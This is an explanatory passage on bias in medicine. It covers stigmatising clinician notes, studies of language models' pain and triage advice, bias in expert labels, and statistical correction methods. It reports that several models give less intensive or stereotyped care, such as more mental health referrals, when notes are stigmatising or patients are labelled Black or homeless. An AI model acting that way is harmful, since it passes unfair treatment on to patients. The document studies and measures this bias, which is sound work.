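In their notes, clinicians describe Black patients in negative terms more often than they do white patients. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, analysed 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients, written at a Chicago medical centre between January 2019 and October 2020. They searched for 15 descriptions, such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refuse". These words can be harmless (a "non-compliant balloon" is a medical device), so the researchers sorted 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a model on them to recognise the negative uses.

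About 8% of patients had at least one negative description. The odds of having one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24), after adjustment for insurance, other illnesses and several other factors. Some of the descriptions must be accurate, such as "refused" for a patient who turned down a blood test. But Sun and colleagues point out that patients may skip treatment because they can't afford it or don't trust doctors, and calling them "noncompliant" blames them for it. We can't tell from the counts how many of the descriptions were unfair.

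Such language is also associated with patients' diagnoses. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, used the Chicago notes again to study patients with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Nearly all of these patients were Black. Negative descriptions appeared in 15% of notes on these patients, 14% of notes on other patients with opioid use disorder, 7% of notes on other Black patients, and 3% of notes on patients who were not Black and had none of the conditions studied. Opioid use disorder had 1.4 times as large an effect as being Black.

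One doctor's description can also reappear in many later notes. Sun and colleagues cite research in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes and imported most of the rest. They also cite an experiment by Goddu and colleagues, in which clinicians who read a stigmatising version of an invented note planned less aggressive pain treatment than those who read a neutral version.

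### How models respond to the wording

Language models react much as Goddu's clinicians did. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Clinicians wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (chronic widespread pain that no test can confirm). They replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, but left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. In a version expressing doubt, a patient "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10. Each model chose one of four treatment plans, scored 0 for the least intensive, 50 for the middle two and 100 for the most intensive.

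All nine models chose less intensive treatment when given stigmatising notes. One stigmatising sentence was enough to change their choices, and adding more changed them further. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. Stigmatising language mattered far more than the patient's stated race, age or gender, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a shift from overt to hidden bias.

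But the experiment provides little evidence about race and opioids, because only the sickle cell case involved choosing an opioid and every patient in it was Black. More intensive treatment is also not always better. In that case, the top score went to a dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, four times as large as the dose that scored 50.

Some of the rewritten phrases also changed the medical information. One version of a note described a patient as "narcotic dependent", while the neutral version described him as having 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needing opioids for them. A careful doctor would interpret these descriptions differently, so part of the models' reaction may be reasonable. But if a description is unfair, a model that responds reasonably to it still passes on the unfairness.

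Huang's team tried two remedies on the model that reacted most strongly in each case. Letting the model reason at length reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, apparently because the models were poor at spotting the phrases that influenced them.

The racial disparity this would create depends on how common such wording is. Suppose a model recommends an opioid for 60% of patients with neutral notes and 40% of those with negative ones. At the Chicago rates of 7% and 3%, it would recommend opioids for 58.6% of Black patients and 59.4% of the comparison group, a gap of less than one percentage point. Most of the harm would fall on the few patients with such phrases in their records. The real gap could be larger, because the Chicago word list omitted "insists" and "claims", which Huang's team treated as typical signs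 of doubt.

### Medical literature as training text

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of training text by training nine small models from scratch, one for each combination of three model designs and three collections of text. One collection came mainly from medical journals and the other two from the general web. They then gave the models cases of patients in pain, with and without a stated ethnicity, and measured how likely each model was to name various painkillers.

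Describing the patient as Black tended to make the models trained on medical literature more likely to name painkillers. It tended to make the web-trained models less likely to name them, especially drugs other than opioids. The medical training data contained published research and guidelines, not patients' notes. Some of that research describes the undertreatment of Black patients' pain, which might explain the increase, but the experiment did not test this.

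The study compared patients of a stated ethnicity with a patient of no stated ethnicity, so these results do not measure a gap between Black and white patients. The web-trained models also became less likely to name opioids when the case described the patient as white. The study's score is the number of drugs that became significantly more likely minus the number that became less likely, so it ignores the size of each change. Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that some of the sensitivity to stated ethnicity would shrink in larger models. Theirs had at most 179 million parameters (adjustable values), while models in ordinary use typically have billions.

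### Conflicting results on pain

*Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024) found no racial difference in the opioid advice given by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The researchers took 40 real cases of headache, back, abdominal or musculoskeletal pain from a Boston hospital database, removed the patient's race and sex, and created a version of each case for every combination of six racial categories and two sexes, 480 in all. GPT-4 most often rated the pain as severe and Gemini as moderate, yet Gemini was more likely to recommend opioids, according to the hospital group Mass General Brigham's press release, *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*.

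In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) took the experiment Hoffman had run on medical trainees and repeated it on the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They told the models to answer as trainees of the same age, sex and year of study as the 222 in the original experiment. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements about Black people's bodies, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees.

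Deb and Rodman conclude that when the models endorse false beliefs, they underestimate Black patients' pain. The evidence for this is weak, because the analysis pooled the models' answers with those of the trainees in Hoffman's study, whose results had first suggested the link. The test for whether GPT-4 differed from the trainees was also too imprecise to detect even a very large difference.

A much larger experiment did find differences. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 write 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in patients with cancer, and two physicians checked them. Each case had 34 versions. One used only the word "patient", and the others added a race, income, housing status, sexual orientation, gender identity or a combination of these. Ten models each answered ten questions about every version, for a total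 of 3.4 million answers.

The table compares the unlabelled patient with a patient described as Black and homeless, the group with the highest rate of opioid advice.

| Models' answers | No background given | Black and homeless |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid advised, no cancer | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| Opioid advised, cancer | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Anxiety treatment advised, no cancer | 35% | 39% |
| Anxiety treatment advised, cancer | 39% | 47% |
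| Psychological stress said to affect the pain, no cancer | 49% | 84% |

For opioids, Omar and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.73 for Black homeless patients without cancer, which makes the gap sound much larger than 3.3 percentage points. The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 1.15. The reported figure is higher because their statistical model compares versions of the same case. Many cases probably get the same advice whoever the patient is, so a large shift in the few borderline cases can produce a small overall gap. They also write that the rate of opioid advice exceeded 90% for some groups with cancer, but the highest average they report is 84.8%.

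Homelessness had a much larger effect than race. The odds ratio for opioid advice was 1.64 for homeless patients of no stated race and 1.61 for white homeless patients, close to the figure for Black homeless patients. Among gay and lesbian patients, it was 1.31 for Black patients and 1.21 for white patients. Models also scored each patient's risk of addiction, drug-seeking and not following treatment, and Omar and colleagues combined these scores into one. The unlabelled patient scored 2.84. Describing the patient only as homeless added 1.45 points, while describing the patient as white subtracted 0.09.

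### Why the models did not copy undertreatment

Clinicians in American emergency departments have tended to give Black patients fewer opioids, so a model that copied their prescriptions would recommend fewer. The models Omar tested recommended slightly more for several groups of Black patients. They also gave nearly identical pain scores to every group, unlike the physicians Staton studied. A written case states the patient's own pain score and includes no face or manner to misread, so a model reading it avoids the steps at which clinicians often start to underestimate pain.

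Omar and colleagues suggest that the models rely on stereotypes in their training text. Text about homeless people may often mention opioid use, which could make models more likely to recommend an opioid, while text about poverty may link being poor to addiction risk and make models withhold the drug. The models did recommend opioids less often for low-income patients than for the unlabelled patient (odds ratio 0.78), although the low-income patients' risk scores were higher. Developers' efforts to prevent discrimination might also make a model overcompensate for groups known to be undertreated. The experiment did not test either explanation.

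The comparison also doesn't show which group received the right advice. The advice for the unlabelled patient is a baseline and isn't necessarily correct, and the average pain in the cases was about 6 out of 10, a level at which doctors can reasonably disagree about opioids.

The answers about psychological stress look more like clinicians' doubts about some patients' pain. In the models' answers, stress affected the pain of 39% of white patients without cancer, 49% of unlabelled patients and 84% of Black homeless patients. Homelessness is stressful, and stress can make pain worse, so some increase is reasonable. But the odds ratio was 8.35 for Black homeless patients and 5.51 for white homeless patients, although their injuries and living situation were the same. A doctor who reads that a patient's pain is partly psychological may search less thoroughly for a physical cause.

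Differences in design could explain much of the conflict with Young's result. Young and colleagues varied only race and sex, so they could not have found the effects of homelessness or sexual orientation. They also had just 80 versions for each race, so a gap of three percentage points would be only two or three answers. Omar's percentages are based on 5,000 answers per group for each type of pain. The models also differed, and Omar's had to choose from eight treatment levels, while Young's wrote a full pain plan.

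Young's use of real notes is a strength, but every version of a case kept the wording that a clinician had used about one actual patient. The test could therefore detect a reaction to the word "Black", but not a bias that reaches the model through the tone of Black patients' notes. The two studies may not disagree much on race alone, since the effect in Omar's data appears small enough for Young's test to have missed it.

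### Urgency, scans and mental health

Omar's team also tested advice beyond pain, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's press release *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. The 2026 review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.

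If the advice for the unlabelled patient was right, this would mean too much of some kinds of care for a Black patient. Other research points towards too little care. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups, and another that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

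In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found that differences between patient groups were no smaller than with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 still rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent and recommended less advanced testing for them. It recommended mental health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it for 41% to 73% of patients in comparable groups.

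A related study of stomach and bowel disease, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues' *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (2025), found that ten models referred homeless patients of every race for mental health assessment more often. These studies share several researchers and a method, so they are not independent evidence. Huang's independent test of newer models found that stated demographics had little effect, but it did not include homelessness, the label with the strongest effects in Omar's work on pain. Its result is therefore not evidence that the 2026 models have overcome the problem.

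### Doctors as raters and graders

Bias can also enter through doctors' ratings. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model to favour answers with high predicted ratings.

Suppose doctors compare advice to give morphine with advice to give paracetamol for the same fracture. They prefer morphine in 80 of 100 comparisons when the patient is white and 60 of 100 when the patient is Black. A model that always gave the answer doctors preferred more often would recommend morphine to both, so its advice would not show the doctors' bias. If doctors preferred morphine in only 45 of the comparisons for Black patients, the model would recommend paracetamol to every Black patient and morphine to every white patient. Real training does not usually push a model that far, but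 the example shows that a modest bias among raters could vanish or become much larger in the model's advice.

A scoring guide is also a label, because it defines the correct answers that developers use to score a model. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. Such criteria can contain outdated ideas about race. For example, under a guide that required the 2009 kidney formula, a model would lose points for using the 2021 formula for a Black patient. Scoring criteria can also contain contestable views about treatment, such as the rule in Huang's scoring that the most intensive plan deserves full marks.

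Doctors can disagree about whether an answer is biased. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026), Akhras, Antaki and colleagues asked GPT-4o two sets of questions about dying patients in July 2024. One set had 100 questions, many with a prejudiced premise, such as that Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain. The other had 84 pairs of scenarios, with the two in each pair differing only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative care physicians, two in Montreal and one in London, graded every answer with the same guide after a joint training session.

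The doctors who graded GPT-4o's answers reported bias in 33% of their ratings for the direct questions, most often because the model had not challenged the premise. For the paired scenarios, they reported bias in 26% of their ratings, but they often disagreed about which pairs were biased. At least one doctor saw bias in 57% of the pairs, while at least two saw it in only 15%. One doctor's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two.

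In one pair of questions, GPT-4o was asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain. It recommended them for both the white and the Hispanic patient. For the Hispanic patient, it also advised considering cultural factors and addressing fears of addiction. All three physicians called this stereotyping, but only two thought it could lead a doctor to withhold opioids. The advice is suspect because GPT-4o gave it only for the Hispanic patient, though asking about fears is good practice with any patient.

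These grades measure doctors' opinions of a model's bias, not the doctors' own bias. Testing the doctors would require showing them the same answer to the same case, randomly changing only the patient's race, and comparing their scores. Neither Akhras and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues did this. Akhras's graders saw both versions side by side and knew they were looking for bias, so they had good reason to treat the patients equally.

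Akhras and colleagues cite an experiment by Fiscella and colleagues in which actors posing as patients with cancer pain visited doctors unannounced, a kind of study that the National Academies' committee could not find in 2002. Doctors with stronger implicit racial bias prescribed opioids less often to Black patients and more often to white ones. If such doctors wrote or applied a scoring guide for models' medical advice, they might agree closely with one another and still give higher marks to a model that recommended too little treatment for Black patients.

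## Ways to detect and correct biased expert labels

Developers who distrust a label usually ask more experts. For example, they might have three radiologists instead of one read each X-ray, then take the majority view. This removes mistakes that the experts make separately, but not the ones they share.

Suppose that each nurse's pain estimate equals the true pain plus a shared error *b* and an individual error with standard deviation *σ*. If *n* nurses rate the same patient, the average squared error of their mean rating is

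*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

If nurses tend to score Black patients one point too low (*b* = −1) and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 2, one nurse's average squared error is 5. Averaging the scores of 16 nurses reduces it to 1.25, but adding more nurses can't reduce it below 1, because averaging reduces label noise and not label bias.

A majority vote can widen a racial gap. In the invented hospital from the first section, nurses recognise severe pain in 60% of the Black patients who have it and 80% of the white patients who do. The table shows the share of each group whose severe pain most nurses on a panel would record. It compares panels whose nurses miss patients independently with panels whose nurses all miss the same patients, perhaps the ones who look calm.

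| Nurses on the panel | Independent misses: Black patients | Independent misses: white patients | Same misses: Black patients | Same misses: white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% | 60% | 80% |
| 25 | 85% | 100% | 60% | 80% |

If nurses miss pain independently of one another, a panel of five detects more pain in both groups than a single nurse does, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 26 percentage points. Narrowing the gap takes a much larger panel. If the nurses all miss pain in the same patients, adding more nurses doesn't change the result.

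### What agreement measures

Developers often report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out their same number of positive labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

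Two nurses in the invented hospital rate its 200 Black patients, 100 of whom are in severe pain. Each records severe pain for only 60 of those 100. If they miss patients independently, they agree on 76% of all cases, compared with 58% expected by chance, and kappa is 0.43 (0.18 / 0.42). If they miss the same 40 patients, kappa is 1. Each nurse is equally accurate either way, so the higher kappa reflects only their shared mistakes. Likewise, the ten physicians who set the treatment standard for Hoffman's experiment agreed almost unanimously about opioids, but that did not prove them right.

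Kappa is still worth calculating separately by race. If misses were independent, kappa would be 0.67 for the hospital's white patients and lower for its Black patients, so a developer could tell that the Black patients' labels are noisier. But equal kappas would not be evidence that the labels are unbiased.

### Blinding and diverse panels

If raters share an error because they know the patient's race, hiding the race removes that error. The Cincinnati researchers hid it thoroughly, rewriting psychiatric interviews in neutral English. A developer can also use blinding to detect bias, by randomly assigning some raters the full record and others the same record without signs of race. If the racial gap in labels is larger among raters who saw race, that knowledge probably influenced them.

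Hiding a patient's race from experts doesn't remove bias that is already in the record. An expert who reads "insists his pain is a 10" may doubt the patient without knowing his race. Blinded experts who apply the standard knee scale will still miss the damage it leaves out. Blinding also doesn't help dermatologists see redness on dark skin, and in psychiatry it removes cultural background that an expert may need to interpret a symptom.

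Recruiting raters from different backgrounds works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five nurses each recognise severe pain in 60% of Black patients, and a developer replaces two of them with nurses who recognise it in 80%. If all five miss patients independently, the sensitivity of the panel's majority vote for Black patients rises from 68% to 82%. If the three original nurses all miss the same 40% of patients, they outvote the two new nurses on those patients and sensitivity stays at 60%. Developers should keep each rater's answer and look at who disagrees, because a majority vote discards this information.

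It is unclear whether raters of different races make different mistakes. Black participants in Trawalter's experiments also assumed that Black people feel less pain, and the review of skin diagnosis found no significant effect of the assessor's skin type. For skin diagnosis, experience with dark skin seems a better criterion for choosing raters, since doctors who saw mostly white patients did worse on dark skin.

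### Learning from cases on which experts agree

Most hospital records contain only one clinician's decision per case, so researchers can't calculate kappa from them. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate agreement indirectly by training a model to predict the expert's decision from the case record. If a well-calibrated model gives a type of case a 95% chance of a particular decision, experts nearly always make that decision in such cases.

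However, one doctor might have seen all the cases of that kind. The method therefore calculates how much each prediction would change if a given expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and drops cases where one or a few experts determine the result. It uses the experts' decisions as training labels for the remaining cases and an observed outcome, such as whether the patient was later admitted to hospital, for all others.

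They tested this on Boston emergency records with 20 simulated experts. In the simulation, patients needed priority if they would be admitted, reported severe pain or were over 65. A model trained on admission alone had an AUC of 0.80 in predicting this need, and one trained on the combined label reached 0.86. The gain was the same when the simulated experts wrongly turned away most of the younger patients who had no pain but would be admitted.

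De-Arteaga and colleagues then made the experts biased against women. When every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the combined label still did slightly better than admission alone (an AUC of 0.81 against 0.80), because those decisions were too inconsistent to be included in it. When every expert turned away every woman, the AUC fell to 0.60. The method therefore doesn't protect against a bias that all the experts apply consistently. The nurses in the invented hospital miss 40% of Black patients in severe pain, which is too inconsistent to damage the label in this way.

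De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show whether experts agree because they are right. They suggest checking how much the combined label changes the gap between groups in the share of patients selected. That gap changed by 59 percentage points in the simulation where the method failed, compared with 10 to 21 points in the others. A large change may signal a problem but does not prove one, since correcting a bad label also changes who is selected, as happened when Obermeyer's team predicted illness instead of cost.

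### Replacing the expert's label

If an expert's judgement is biased, a developer can look for a label that doesn't depend on it. Patients' own reports are the obvious choice for pain, and Pierson's team used them to train a neural network on knee X-rays. But these reports are noisy, and patients who expect not to be believed may change their answers.

Later outcomes, such as organ failure or death, depend less on clinicians' opinions, but treatment alters them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients arrive with equally serious infections. Prompt treatment cuts the risk of organ failure from 50% to 20%, and doctors promptly treat 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. Organ failure then develops in 32 Black patients and 26 white patients. A model trained on this outcome would rate Black patients as the sicker group on arrival, the opposite of the nurses' error.

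Outcomes also reflect the rest of a patient's life. Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life a scan would save. Coots and colleagues report a concern that these models penalise Black patients, whose life expectancy is lower on average for reasons such as income and geography. Even if a scan found their cancer equally early, the models would predict fewer years saved, so a programme that ranked people by this label would place them lower.

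When everyone gets the same test, as with the UK Biobank's blood tests, doctors don't decide whom to test. This is expensive and exposes healthy people to false alarms, and no such test exists for pain.

### Using a second label as a check

A hospital can use a better label to detect bias even when it has too few examples of that label to train a model. It can check whether patients with the same score have the same rate of the better label in every group. Mhasawade and colleagues work out when this check is valid.

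In the invented hospital, a model that predicted the nurses' entries gave a score of 0.40 to white patients with a 50% chance of severe pain and Black patients with a 67% chance. If patients in both groups report severe pain 90% of the time when they have it and never otherwise, 45% of white patients and 60% of Black patients with that score will report it, which reveals the bias. If Black patients instead report severe pain only about two-thirds of the time when they have it, both figures will be about 45%, and the bias in the patients' reports will hide the bias in the nurses' entries.

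An unbiased second label that results from the true state, such as a pain rating, can reveal bias but can't rule it out without a further assumption. If the label differs between groups with equal scores, this proves that their true risk differs. If it doesn't differ, the label may just be too noisy to show a real difference. When the second label instead causes the true state, as a dose of painkiller affects pain later that night, the absence of a gap proves that the true risk is equal, but a gap doesn't prove that it is unequal.

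### Pulse oximeters

Labels taken from an instrument instead of a clinician can still be biased. Sjoding and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A model trained with oximeter readings as labels would learn to miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients with these readings as in white patients.

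Arterial samples are the better label, but doctors take them only from some patients, usually sicker ones. A developer who switched to them would remove the instrument's bias but introduce bias from how doctors choose whom to test.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, first warned about the accuracy of pulse oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. It prepared *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024) for a meeting of its outside advisers. When it announced new recommendations in January 2025, the FDA said current evidence suggests some differences in accuracy between lighter and darker skin.

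In those recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to test devices across the range of skin pigmentation. Devices that perform comparably on all skin tones should carry a prominent statement saying so. According to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, the agency promised a review within 30 days to manufacturers who only want to add such a statement, and the guidance excludes wellness gadgets that the FDA does not review.

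None of this is binding. The FDA document was still a draft in April 2026, marked "Not for implementation", and the agency intends it to replace its 2013 guidance once it is final. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a critique by Michael Lipnick and others, who welcome the draft but warn that it could cause unintended harm unless it is refined. They add that the problem was first reported in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago.

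### Rare disease or rare recognition

When no better label exists, the remaining option is to estimate the error and correct for it. Suppose clinicians miss some cases but never diagnose a healthy patient. For patients with characteristics *x* in group *a*,

P(*L* = 1 | *x*, *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *a*) × *s*(*x*, *a*),

where *s* is the clinicians' sensitivity. The records contain only the left-hand side. In the invented health system from the section on prediction models, 14% of Black patients have a diagnosis, which fits any of these explanations:

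| True share with the disease | Share of cases that clinicians recognise | Share with a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 100% | 14% |
| 20% | 70% | 14% |
| 28% | 50% | 14% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A larger sample makes the estimate of the 14% more precise but doesn't help in choosing a row. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes unequal underdiagnosis as unsolvable from patients' characteristics and outcomes alone. Every correction therefore needs an extra assumption or extra information.

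Collecting more records with the same biased labels does not correct the bias. In experiments on seven datasets, Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. This caused less discrimination than earlier literature had suggested, while label bias combined with inputs that reveal the group could be far more damaging. If a hospital adds thousands of Black patients' records that contain the same mistakes, its model will mostly learn those mistakes more precisely.

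Testing a random sample of undiagnosed patients does add information. In the invented health system, 820 white and 860 Black patients have no diagnosis, and 20 and 60 of them are ill. If the hospital tested 200 undiagnosed patients from each group, it would find about 5 ill white patients and 14 ill Black patients. Scaled up, these results would point to the right row of the table, but imprecisely, because a difference that size is only just distinguishable from chance. This method requires an accurate test and patients who agree to have it.

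### Correcting for patients who were never tested

Chang and Wiens make up for the missing information by assuming that patients with the same recorded symptoms have the same risk of disease whatever their race, but that race may influence who gets a test. Their method adapts expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses.

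1. Train a model of disease on the tested patients only.
2. Train another model, on everyone, to estimate each patient's chance of having a test (*t*) from their symptoms and group.
3. Give each patient a provisional label *Q*. For tested patients this is the result, and for the others it is the disease model's current estimate, which might be 0.30 instead of the usual 0.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, choosing its estimates *y* to make the following sum as small as possible: loss(*Q*, *y*) + *Q* × loss(*L*, *y* × *t*).
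5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The loss measures how badly a prediction fits a label. The first term keeps the estimate close to the provisional label. In the second term, *y* × *t* is the chance that a patient is both ill and tested, and so has a positive record. An untested patient has no positive record, so this term lowers the estimate, and lowers it more if a test was likely. An untested patient with a provisional label of 0.30 would get an estimate of about 0.24 if the chance of a test was 90%, and 0.29 if it was 10%.

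A model that counts untested patients as healthy places patients from rarely tested groups too low in its risk ranking. Lowering other patients' scores by a larger amount helps correct the order. The adjusted scores are meant for ranking patients, so a hospital should not read them as exact risks.

In one set of simulations by Chang and Wiens, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to be tested. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.79 for their new method. Training on tested patients alone gave a higher median, 0.82, but was less reliable, with a worst result of 0.62 compared with 0.77 for the new method. They also found that the simple approach is good enough when doctors test most patients, and that every method corrects bias poorly when they test very few.

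They then used records of 5,301 Black and white intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true and hid some of them by simulating doctors who tested selectively. The method's median AUC was 0.62, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller performance gap between Black and white patients than the method did, though one of those three ranked patients worse than chance. Because the experiment treated the recorded diagnoses as true, it cannot show whether the method corrects the bias that real doctors leave in sepsis records.

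The assumption fails if doctors act on something that the record leaves out. For example, if they test the patients who look ill, tested patients are sicker than untested ones with the same recorded symptoms, so step 1 overestimates the untested patients' risk. The assumption also fails when a disease presents differently in different groups. The method has no test results to learn from when doctors never test a certain kind of patient.

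### Correcting for late diagnosis of kidney disease

For a disease that gets steadily worse, the stage at diagnosis provides the extra information. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, each with 20 recorded cases of kidney disease. Doctors caught 10 of the cases early in one group but only 2 in the other. They are probably finding the disease later in the second group, which leaves more early cases undiscovered.

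Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues turn this idea into a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of states that nobody observes directly, each depending on the one before. They divide five years into half-year intervals. In each interval a patient has no kidney disease, early disease or late disease, and cannot improve from one interval to the next. The records show whether the patient had a urine test and, after a diagnosis, the stage of the disease.

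The researchers use the model to estimate how often people develop the disease, how quickly it moves from early to late, and how often patients with given characteristics have a test. They choose the rates that make the recorded histories most probable. For each undiagnosed patient, they calculate the probability that the patient would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group. They draw a new label with roughly that probability, keep existing diagnoses, and train an ordinary prediction model on the resulting labels.

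The calculation assumes that early disease progresses equally fast in everyone, because faster progression would also produce more late diagnoses. It also assumes that the tests are perfect and that testing rates in late disease are the same for all patients. The team checked the first two assumptions in simulations, using the ratio of observed to predicted cases in the underdiagnosed group. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and higher values mean that the model underestimates risk.

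| Simulation | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.20 |

When the disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, the corrected model overshot, with a ratio of 0.90.

The team then applied the method to 123,460 UK Biobank participants, 3,524 of whom had a diagnosis within five years. Diabetes had by far the largest effect on testing, and people with it had 10.4 times the odds of a urine test in any half-year. Women had 0.69 times the odds of men. Non-white participants had 1.49 times the odds of white participants, and people in the most deprived fifth had 1.11 times the odds of the rest.

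The result for race is the opposite of what a developer worried about undertesting would expect. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues chose white men outside the most deprived fifth, with diabetes, hypertension and heart disease, as the reference group because they expected them to have the shortest delays. The results for ethnicity and deprivation contradicted that expectation. The researchers suggest that non-white and deprived patients may have had other illnesses that the model left out.

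Among participants without diabetes, the correction improved the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. This is much weaker evidence than the simulations, because the team scored the models against labels that its own method had filled in. If the assumptions are wrong, the training and test labels are wrong in the same way. The model's estimate that doctors had diagnosed 58% of cases by the end of the five years is better support, because it is in line with earlier British research. A proper check would be to test the blood and urine of a random sample of undiagnosed participants.

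### Race as a correcting input

Sometimes the label is sound but the inputs are less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* that a model should then include the patient's race, so that it can give those inputs less weight for that group. They predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southern United States would develop bowel cancer within ten years.

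Black participants had slightly more bowel cancer than white participants (1.5% compared with 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% compared with 8.4%), and more didn't know whether they had one. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among white participants, but with no detectable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29). Adding race improved the risk estimates but barely changed how well they ranked participants by risk (the AUC among Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611).

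Missing family histories can explain only a small part of these results. If Black participants had a family history as often as white participants, about 2.7% of the Black participants with no recorded history would have one. If their risk were 1.74 times as high, they would raise the group's average risk by about 2%. But Black participants with no recorded history had 38% higher odds of cancer than white participants with none recorded. Missing entries also would not stop the histories that people did report from predicting cancer.

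Race in this model is therefore probably mostly a proxy for other things, such as unequal screening or environment, which the study also mentions. This weakens the explanation more than the practical argument, because the model with race still matched the recorded cancers better in both groups.

The practical argument depends on the label, which here came from cancer registries, death records and surveys. These sources rely much less on one clinician's impression than a pain estimate does. According to the same study, adding race may not help when the label is biased, as it is in the invented health system. Mhasawade and colleagues argue more generally that fitting a biased label more closely for each group, for example with separate models, can create unfairness with respect to the true state.

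Race adjustments face other objections even when the label is sound. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that they may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to minorities. Coots and colleagues describe the concern that they encourage doctors to treat race as biological. One of their examples is a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than white women. Its developers later removed race without losing overall accuracy, but did not report how accurate the new version was for each group.

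Coots and colleagues would judge a model by its effects on patients' health, not by its inputs. By that standard, race belongs in a bowel cancer model if including it leads to useful screening for people who would otherwise go without, but it doesn't belong in a model that predicts clinicians' pain estimates. Even for bowel cancer, it would be better to collect complete family histories. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, call the subject highly contentious, and better data would remove some of the reason for the dispute.

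### Legal duties

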